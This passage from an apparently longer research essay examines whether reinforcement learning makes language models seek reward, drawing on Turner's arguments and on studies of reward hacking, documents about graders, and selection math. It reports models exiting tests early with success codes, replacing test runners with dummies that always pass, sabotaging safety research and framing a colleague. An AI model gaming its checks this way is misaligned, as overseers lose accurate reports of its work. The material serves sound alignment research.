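Turner's remaining reply is that real agents do not meet the conditions under which some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the policy that earns the most reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value back to the situations that lead there. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world brought a huge reward, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's present position, and the agent would set out to get some. Turner argues that no sensible agent explores widely enough for such a proof to apply, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

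A policy gradient instead learns from the actions the agent samples. Turner gives the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth 1 point, and then enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, it can avoid that part of the maze. It then never experiences the larger reward, and no update pushes it toward blueberries.

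Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. His objection assumes that the agent acts on predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. Turner's example also makes strong assumptions, namely that the agent understands its training, wants to protect its current aims, and avoids the blueberry almost perfectly. Daniel Filan noted that training in a complicated environment would also reward trying new things, which works against such caution.

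Avoiding a behavior that earns reward would be especially hard for a language model, because the training code samples each token at random and developers choose the tasks. Over the 5.3 million episodes used to train R1-Zero, a behavior with a one-in-10,000 chance per episode would have occurred about 530 times, and each success could have made it more likely.

Christiano also questioned whether a model would need to explore at all. He asked how GPT-3, an early large language model, began to use the meanings of words instead of just statistical associations between them if gradient descent could strengthen only existing ways of thinking. Turner answered that GPT-3 learned from text that supplied the right next word, so its gradient pointed directly toward better predictions. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to sample a better action before training can reinforce it.

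Limited exploration is a good reason to doubt that training will teach a model to seize its reward, because seizing a reward button takes an unusual sequence of actions that an agent might never try. It is a poor reason to doubt that training will teach the model to please its grader. Pleasing a grader often takes only small changes to ordinary answers, such as more confidence or neater formatting, and the model already makes these changes some of the time.

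More recent work leaves open which motivations training will produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the same reasoning supports both the prediction that models will seek reward and Turner's prediction that they will have many context-dependent habits, because either kind of motivation would lead to behavior that training favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* concludes that which motivation emerges depends on other properties. A single aim that applies everywhere may have an advantage because more situations reinforce it, but a model with such an aim could want to be the version that developers deploy rather than want reward.

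### Who is aiming at reward

Part of the disagreement is about words, because what "the agent" optimizes can mean the target of the training algorithm or the target of the policy. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, proposed separating the two. The algorithm's target is reward, since its update estimates the gradient of the average reward. The policy's target is whatever its choices aim at, which could be trash, the right-hand wall or reward.

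Turner later described an argument with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that shows how easily this happens. After Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop, Turner disputed what he took to be a claim that trained policies maximize reward by default. A reader suggested that Bengio had been describing what training selects for, while Turner had been describing the goals of the resulting policy. Turner disagreed and pointed out that the next slide had cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues. He acknowledged that Bengio had later seemed to back down from the claim.

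The researchers who build these systems also aim for reward, choosing algorithms, settings and training runs to get policies that score highly. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Eric Drexler wrote that "developers, RL systems, and agents have distinct purposes and roles". Turner's argument about what gradient descent can reach concerns a single run, but if a policy gets stuck because it never tries a better strategy, its developers can change the tasks, encourage more exploration or start again. Their choices favor whatever scores well, though, and a policy can score well for many reasons besides wanting reward.

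Turner's second claim is compatible with the fact that designers often write a reward function to express what they want, because the numbers still affect the agent only through reinforcement. Practitioners already accept this when they use reward shaping, which gives extra reward for steps toward a goal. For example, a grader might give half a point for writing "7 × 13" and subtract it at the end, even though its designers don't value the factorization itself. Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written an earlier paper on agents whose goals differ from their training objective, accepted Turner's description of the mechanism but saw no conflict with calling reward an objective, so their disagreement on this point is mainly about terminology.

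### Gaming the specification and pursuing the signal

By 2025, language models were exploiting flawed tests so often that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might rewrite the reward function to return the largest possible number, or search for the text that a particular reward model scores highest. Specification gaming is scoring well in unintended ways, such as by hardcoding the answers to unit tests. Turner considers nearly all the reward hacking observed so far to be specification gaming, which his essay made no predictions about.

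Like the boat-racing agent, a model can game a specification without wanting reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* explains how training on human ratings could cause this. People approve of some answers that they would reject if they knew more, and training reinforces whatever produced those answers.

Turner's distinction is useful, but his original definition leaves it unclear. A model that hardcodes test answers gets a reward without completing the task. If it reliably did this even when it could have written a working program that the tests would wrongly reject, it would meet the definition of a reward optimizer without interfering with the reward signal. Turner's later test for a reward optimizer excludes this case because it also requires the model to try to influence the signal itself.

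Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose a grader rewards fast programs, and a model rewrites the timer so that it always reports zero seconds. The reward function still runs as its designers wrote it, but on a false measurement, as it did when Cohen's agent held a piece of paper in front of the camera. Rewriting the timer looks like specification gaming if the timer counts as part of the task, and like reward optimization if it counts as part of the grader.

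A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive either. Turner notes that when a model writes that an action will earn a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. It may also want reward for its own sake, and his first claim rules out only this last possibility.

### What depends on the reward being hidden

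The reward only scales a change to the weights, so the update works just as well on a policy that has no representation of the reward. Training a policy on reward therefore does not by definition make reward its goal.

Even if this argument is correct, some policies could still aim at reward. Gwern Branwen argued in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that an algorithm that does not itself pursue reward can still train a system that does, and he gave the bandit network as an example. A policy that never observes its reward could also aim at it, if it learned the concept of reward elsewhere and earned more reward by acting on it.

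Turner's argument does not need the reward to be hidden. His trash-collecting agent knows what the button does and avoids pressing it because of the motives it already has. In response, the commenter Wei Dai imagined an agent that reads its reward as an input. Out of curiosity, the agent notices that its behavior affects this number and asks itself whether to increase it on purpose. Even if it answers no, Dai suggested, training could gradually change the answer to yes, because that would bring more reward. Pope replied that gradient updates would not push the agent toward yes unless it sometimes tried answering yes. They disagreed about exploration, as Turner and Christiano had. Hiding the reward removes only the start of Dai's scenario, because the agent then has no number to be curious about.

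| Claim | What hiding the reward contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reward does not by definition produce an agent that wants it | Direct support | Nothing |
| A reward function does not express goals | Little, since this would hold even if the agent saw its reward | An update rule that uses reward only to adjust the weights |
| Early in training, the agent thinks only about the task | Some support, since its input contains no reward | No knowledge of reward from another source |
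| Reward will not become the agent's main motive | Little | Task motives that form first and survive later training, even when pleasing the grader earns more |

The claim about early thoughts is especially doubtful for language models. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. He has since accepted that such a model knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start.

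## What text about training supplies, and what it cannot

Turner no longer applies his argument about early training to language models, because pretraining has already taught them the concept of reward. In the small model of the trash-collecting agent, the expectation of reward, $f_R$, could be above zero from the first episode.

Turner also worries that text about AI could be self-fulfilling. A model might learn during pretraining that smart AIs always try to get reward. If it later sees itself as a smart AI, it could act the way it predicts such AIs would. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. It would count as spontaneous if, for example, a model became a reward optimizer even though its pretraining text contained nothing about reinforcement learning, reward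 hacking or AI alignment.

Text about training could affect a model in two ways. The model could learn from it what earns reward, or it could imitate a character the text describes. A model that imitates an AI that seeks reward might have learned nothing about its own grader.

### Three things a model would need to know

To choose actions because its grader rewards them, a model needs more than the concept of reward:

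| What the model needs to know | Example | What text can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models by reward | Coding models earn reward for passing tests | Nearly all of it, from papers, code and posts |
| This applies to the model now acting | "I am one of these models, and this is a training episode" | A description of such models, in which the model has to recognize itself |
| What this grader rewards | The tests for this task check only the exit code | What graders usually reward, plus details of any grader that someone described before the training text was collected |

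Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, use a story to explain the step from general knowledge to knowledge about oneself. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He will not look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could describe in detail how developers train language models without using that knowledge in its own work.

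Pretraining teaches a model to predict human documents, which it can do without describing itself accurately. Later training may reward accurate self-description, and many prompts tell the model that it is an AI assistant. At least some models apply what they know about training to their own situation. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader will reward. But a model cannot learn from a document written in advance whether the current conversation is a training episode, so it has to infer that from context.

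The particular grader is the hardest thing to learn about from text. Developers keep many of their training environments private, and they can change a grader long after collecting the pretraining text.

### Acting on facts that appear only in documents

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could act on a fact it had only read. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They gave it a question in English and asked how Pangolin would reply. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, so the model had to use the description to work out that it should reply in German.

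When the training text repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases, it reached 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. GPT-3 is out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

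Berglund and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train a model with seven billion weights to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

The first term of the reward runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is. The second is 10 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. One version of the model had read documents about Pangolin, and the other had read the same material without them. The version that had not read about Pangolin wrote increasingly positive reviews, never found the bonus for German, and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95. The version that had read about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 updates and earned a reward of 9.16.

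The documents made a nearly tenfold difference to the reward, although they contained nothing about reward. They described what Pangolin does, which led the model to try answering in German, and training reinforced this. Afterward, the model was following a reinforced habit rather than the description, so it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Reading about a grader's biases

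In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, or scoring any answer lower if it recommends seeing a doctor. They generated news stories, company memos, paper abstracts and other documents about these errors, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study, and trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on them.

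Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning. The simulated reward model made only those 47 errors, and the researchers removed every example response to which one of the other five could have applied.

The trained model also exploited the other five errors. It learned the list of errors from the documents and a tendency to act on it from the later training. Before that training, the model exploited the errors about as often after reading the documents as it had before reading them. Models trained on the 47 errors without the documents exploited the other five much less. Holding out either of two other sets of five errors gave similar results.

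The model also acted on errors it learned about during a conversation. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new finding that reward models give higher scores to code blocks, and asked a question about an unrelated article on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a needless code block. It adopted preferences like this more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the model was trained on the 47 errors, the attribution made almost no difference.

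This is strong evidence that a model can apply text about graders to its own behavior, including details that no reward taught it. Imitation might still explain part of the result. One document described AI coding tools recommending a naming style that most Python programmers avoid, one of the 52 supposed preferences of reward models. After learning 47 of these quirks, the model may have adopted the rest because it had read that AI systems have them. To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents only about what graders reward, not about how models behave. Imitation is a less likely explanation for the results of the test with news articles, because a preference attributed to mathematicians had less effect.

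Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues), using pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The model again exploited held-out errors. Models trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses did not, perhaps because their training didn't include information about how those responses differed from worse ones.

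The replication also found an internal feature that was active when the model applied several unrelated biases, such as recommending films or quoting the populations of countries. It was also active on the documents describing those biases. This suggests that the model had connected its own behavior with what it had read about graders.

### Text about how AI models behave

In an early report from Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that mixed facts about reward with descriptions of behavior. In one set, Claude tries to maximize its reward and always hacks when it can. In the other, Claude never hacks, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. Neither set contained a demonstration of hacking.

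The largest model hacked on 4.7% of tasks before reading any of these documents. The rate rose to 9.1% after the documents that favored hacking and fell to 3.5% after those that opposed it. Most of the smaller models followed this pattern, though one did not hack more after the first set and another did not hack less after the second.

The share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about maximizing reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on documents that favored hacking, and to 2.2% after training on documents that opposed it. After training on the documents that opposed hacking, the model thought more about reward yet hacked less, as we would expect if it had learned that serving the user earns the most reward. But those documents also described Claude as a model that never hacks, so it might have been imitating that description.

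Training similar to what Anthropic uses for its products removed the most harmful effects and weakened the rest. In another experiment, the researchers gave models ordinary supervised training, and afterward all of them rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on the documents favoring hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents evidently still had some influence, which the supervised training had hidden. The researchers used up to 150 million tokens on this one subject and grouped them at the end of pretraining, so ordinary text might have a much smaller effect.

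In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's worry about self-fulfilling text by changing what models read from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they kept the discussion and added synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the text, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved something like deception or seeking power.

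| Text about AI during pretraining | Bad choices, questions matched to the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI made these models choose worse actions, which supports Turner's worry. Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect, and only on questions with matching documents. After identical further training and a prompt to behave well, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

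OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much smaller effects. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions like those above, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, copies trained on documents about either kind of AI behaved as well as or better than copies trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, including coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make alignment more salient.

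The two studies are compatible, since OpenAI used far less of this text, added it late, and followed it with heavy training in reasoning. Neither isolates the effect of text about reward. Tice and colleagues trained a model on data that contained little about AI, but they did not then train it with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether such a model would be less likely to seek reward.

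### Learning to hack with and without prior text

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in documents or in its prompt, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before the tests ran. The model learned to use the tricks and also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) and repeat it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute.

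Golechha and colleagues wrote roughly 70,000 documents describing three tricks and trained four models on them. The models learned about the tricks but mostly did not become more likely to use them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming problems hard enough that honest attempts usually failed. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. When the researchers instead described the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. A model can read a description in the prompt at every step, but it has to recall what it learned from a document.

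In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, no documents or hints about hacks. GPT-OSS-120B had failed to learn cheating from documents in the British study. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range of tasks and chose their order to encourage exploration. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one set of tasks that the researchers had tried to make hard to cheat on, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

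In contrast, *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes great difficulty in getting Qwen 3 models to cheat. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their graders. Each problem description included clues to the flaw, disguised as specifications or error messages. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

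| Study | Models | What researchers told them about hacks | Did they learn to hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Documents | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Documents | No |
| Golechha and colleagues | All four | Description in the prompt | Yes, in most settings |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Nothing | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3, mainly 8B and 14B | Disguised clues in the problem | Very slowly, if at all |

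Documents about hacks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn hacking. They may still help, since Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts. We also can't tell from this comparison what would happen without any text about hacking, because all these models had already been through ordinary pretraining.

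EleutherAI's next experiment measured models' ability to hack separately from their inclination to do so. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, a Qwen model and a GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

General knowledge of hacking also did not include how a new grader worked. In unfamiliar tasks, the models Yudelson and Ivanov had trained often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, sometimes because they had misjudged what would earn reward. In one maze task, the model could have read the file containing the reward function. It usually did not, but the few times it did, it exploited the function successfully.

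### When documents change what a model says but not how it generalizes

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehavior beyond hacking. They suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. The British results fit this explanation only loosely. In one test, models could frame a human colleague for misconduct, and a small Olmo model trained on the documents did so 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another. Other models and tests showed much less misbehavior.

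If a model can learn from text that reward hacking is bad, other text might teach it a more favorable view. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and then taught it to hack by reinforcement learning. The documents had worked by every measure of belief they used. The model approved of hacking when asked directly, defended this view in debates, and described its own hacks more favorably than the original model did.

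After learning to hack, however, this model behaved worse in unrelated situations than one that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. In models that had not been trained on the documents, a single instruction in the training prompt almost entirely prevented the wider misbehavior by expressing the same idea as the documents, that hacking was acceptable in this case.

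Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model had already learned to link hacking with bad behavior from a much larger amount of pretraining text. To test this, they wrote other documents that linked hacking to something new, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents judged more by consequences after learning to hack, but the original model did not. *Model spec midtraining* (2026) also found that documents can change the effect of later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values when earlier documents had explained the trained behavior differently.

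The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of documents differed in more than whether the link was new, and the experiment used only one model and one set of tasks. If the explanation is right, documents should be good at teaching a model what a particular grader rewards, because the model's earlier training data usually contains little on the subject. This would fit the results of Marks and colleagues. Documents would be worse at changing what a model has learned from thousands of stories and papers about AIs that pursue reward.

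### False beliefs that training leaves in place

Text about a grader may be wrong or out of date, and Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can learn which sources to trust. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two news outlets that always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model followed it on 92% of the remaining chatbots. When each was right half the time, the text gave no reason to prefer either, and the figure was 60%. Similarly, a model that never observes its reward has no basis for choosing between two sources that disagree about its grader, unless other text indicates which is right.

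More reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to reject a false belief. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used documents to teach models false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The models kept most of these beliefs when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and when another model argued against the beliefs over several turns. Under scrutiny, the models mainly gave up beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. A false claim about what a company's grader rewards would contradict very little that a model knows.

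A policy that cannot see its reward also cannot test such a claim, for example by adding chocolate to one recipe and leaving it out of the next. It depends on the weight updates to correct the belief. Suppose a single weight $w$ sets how inclined the model is to add chocolate, and $p$ is the probability that it does. If recipes with chocolate earn an average reward of $r_1$ and recipes without it earn $r_0$, the average update is

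$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

With a learning rate of 1, a false belief could meet any of these graders:

| What the model believes | What the grader does | Chance of adding chocolate | Average change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate raises the score | Ignores chocolate | 50% | 0 |
| Chocolate raises the score | Deducts 0.2 for it | 50% | −0.05 |
| Chocolate lowers the score | Adds 0.2 for it | 1% | +0.002 |

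Training can correct the belief only if acting on it reduces reward. When chocolate doesn't affect the grader's score, the model can go on adding it indefinitely. The five held-out errors in the experiment by Marks and colleagues were of this kind. The model had read that reward models favored these behaviors, and it exhibited them even though they didn't affect its own grader's score. When the model wrongly believes that chocolate lowers the score, it loses reward by leaving chocolate out, but it adds chocolate so rarely that training corrects the belief very slowly.

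Even when the grader deducts points, training corrects the behavior but may not correct the belief behind it. The model could stop adding chocolate because it no longer believes that graders like chocolate, or because the belief no longer affects its recipes. Both changes earn the same reward, but in the second case the belief could still influence the model in a task where training never penalized acting on it.

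A false belief can also persist because it leads to good work. In Meinke's example, the model writes proper code because it believes another grader might check it. Even if no such grader exists, the code passes the tests and earns full reward.

Changes to a grader can make a model's beliefs out of date in the same way. Suppose a model has read that human raters prefer long answers, but its developers have since built a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. Long and short answers now earn the same reward, so the model may keep writing long ones in the mistaken belief that they score higher.

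## How training can favor reasoning about a reward the model never sees

A language model may sometimes reason about its grader before reinforcement learning begins, because of what it read in pretraining. If outputs that contain such reasoning score better than the rest, training makes the reasoning more common, even though the model never observes a reward. Paul Christiano made a similar point in objecting to Turner's argument. Researchers have since formalized it mathematically, which lets them work out how fast the reasoning would spread and what could stop it.

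### The Price equation for traits

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*.

A trait is any property that some outputs have and others lack. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly output $y$ shows the trait after prompt $x$. For reasoning about the grader, it could be 1 if the output contains such reasoning and 0 if it does not. The trait level $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's outputs. An update changes the probability of each output by the ratio

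$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{before}}(x,y)}$$

The new trait level is the average of $\omega s$ under the old probabilities. The average of $\omega$ is 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1, so

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The trait therefore becomes more common if the update favored the outputs that have it. A given text's score for mentioning the grader is the same whichever checkpoint wrote it. A trait measured from the model's activations can change even for a fixed text, which adds a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$.

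The reward does not appear in this equation, because it affects the trait only through $\omega$. Suppose that an update multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

and the trait grows in proportion to its covariance with reward. A real network follows this rule only roughly, since an update on one output also changes the probabilities of others.

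A trait can spread in training without causing a higher reward. Soubki and colleagues call the spread of a trait that the reward does not target "hitchhiking". For example, reasoning about the grader might spread because it tends to occur in long, careful answers, even if it adds nothing to the score.

If no output has the trait, $s$ is always zero, so the covariance is zero and the trait cannot grow. Language models give almost every text some probability, so a trait is rarely completely absent. If a trait never appears in the training samples, updates on other outputs could still make it more likely, but training could not reward it directly.

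### How closely the equation tracked real training

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answer. They gave some answers a trait that correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. During training with GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

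With a language model, they had to estimate the covariance from samples. They trained a half-billion-weight model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a simplified version of GRPO. Each prompt suggested an answer, but the grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The trait was the model's tendency to change its answer to match a wrong suggestion, measured from 0 (no influence) to 1 (always copying). Averaged over three runs for each training condition, the estimated change in this trait differed from the measured change by less than 0.016.

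| Suggestions that were correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The questions had four options, so a suggestion that was correct 25% of the time was no better than a random guess. The model came to follow suggestions more often only when doing so earned more reward than guessing would have.

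The researchers also tracked 15 internal features in a two-billion-weight model as it trained on grade-school word problems. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a given text always produced the same feature values. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active. This increase leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

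These results show that modest samples are enough to measure selection in small models, but they don't explain why a trait spread, because the equation is an identity that holds for any update. The equation also can't predict what an update will do, since calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. A forecast needs a further assumption about how reward changes the probabilities.

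### How fast a rare trait could spread

Suppose that outputs that reason about the grader score 0.8 and all others score 0.6, and that each update multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$. The odds of reasoning about the grader then grow by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, at every step. If $p_t$ is the share of outputs with this reasoning after $t$ steps,

$$\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 0.2\,t$$

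If the share starts at 1%, the first step raises it to 1.22%. The Price equation gives the same result. The ratio $\omega$ is 1.219 for outputs with the trait and 0.998 for the others, so the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.221, or 0.22 percentage points. The log-odds start at −4.6 and reach zero, a share of one half, after about 23 steps. A trait that starts at 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2 and takes about 46 steps to reach the same share.

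| Steps | Share if it starts at 1% | Share if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 23 | 50% | 1% |
| 46 | 99% | 50% |

Under this rule, making the trait a hundred times rarer only doubles the time it needs. The starting odds and the score advantage combine like prior odds and evidence in Bayes' rule. The behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting AI systems' motivations, has the same two parts. In this model, a pattern of thought becomes likely if it was likely to begin with and leads to behavior that training favors.

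Biologists call this kind of growth replicator dynamics. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable graders, grouped a model's outputs into recurring ways of reasoning, derived these dynamics for GRPO, and tested the analysis in controlled experiments.

However, the speed depends heavily on the update rule. If a single weight controls whether the model reasons about its grader, an ordinary policy gradient changes that weight by an average of $\alpha\,p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$ per step, as in the example of the bandit whose payoffs swapped. With a learning rate of 1 and the same scores, a trait that starts in 1% of outputs would need about 540 steps to reach half of them, and one that starts in 0.01% would need about 50,000. Under this rule, a trait that starts a hundred times rarer takes almost a hundred times as long to spread.

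A rare trait also has to appear in the samples. Soubki and colleagues drew 256 outputs per update in their runs on word problems, so a trait present in 0.01% of outputs would have appeared about once every 39 updates. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly points out that the reward function can evaluate only the motives that the model explores.

### If ordinary skill catches up first

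The example kept the score gap at 0.2, but the gap can shrink as the model's other outputs improve. As the model gets better at writing programs, for instance, programs written without any thought of the tests will pass more often, so thinking about the tests will raise the score less.

Suppose practice closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each step. If the fraction is 10%, the gaps are 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on, which add up to 2. The log-odds of reasoning about the grader can therefore rise by at most 2, however long training continues.

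| Share of the gap closed per step | Total rise in log-odds | Final share from 1% | Final share from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 10 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 4% | 5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2 | 7% | 0.07% |

The starting frequency of reasoning about the grader now affects whether it becomes common, as well as how quickly. When practice closes 4% of the gap per step, this reasoning ends up in most outputs if it starts in 1% of them but stays rare if it starts in 0.01%.

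The arithmetic experiment shows that a model can end up relying on a shortcut even when it could learn a skill that scores higher. When Soubki and colleagues trained the model without suggestions, it learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Always following suggestions that were 75% accurate would have scored only 0.75, yet in two of three runs at that accuracy, the model ended up following almost all of the wrong suggestions it saw in testing. It had apparently adopted the shortcut before learning enough arithmetic to answer without the suggestions.

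*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, also found that reinforcement learning sometimes raises scores mainly by selecting among strategies the model already has, and less by improving them. When this happens, a pattern of reasoning with an early advantage has time to spread.

### Meinke's toy model

In *Physics of RL* (2026), Alex Meinke asks when this kind of selection would produce a reward-seeker, a model that seeks reward habitually and in many environments. His toy model divides attempts at a task into those with and without reward-seeking reasoning, and tracks the share of reward-seeking attempts and the average score of each group.

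Three quantities determine the outcome:

- The skill gap is how much better the model scores when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't.
- Learnability is how quickly the score in each category improves with practice. The more often the model reasons in a certain way, the more practice it gets.
- Transfer is how much training in one environment affects behavior in another. The habit of reasoning about reward, the skill of doing so profitably and the ordinary skills for each task can all transfer.

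Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with a higher score and spreads before ordinary skill catches up, or if it starts with no advantage but improves fast enough to gain one soon. A commenter on the post suggested that explicit reasoning about reward could improve quickly by helping a model find effective strategies and apply them elsewhere. The commenter added that narrower motives might do this better, because they focus the model on what works in a particular setting.

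When a model trains in many environments, what transfers between them becomes decisive. Turner conceded that varied tasks could all reinforce thinking about reward, while each would reinforce its own skills only narrowly.

A calculation simpler than Meinke's shows the effect. Take the case in which practice closes 10% of the gap per step, and add more tasks with the same scores. Suppose that each additional task contributes 10% as much to the spread of reasoning about the grader as the original task does, but only 1% as much to ordinary skill on the original task. With $N$ tasks, the total rise in log-odds is

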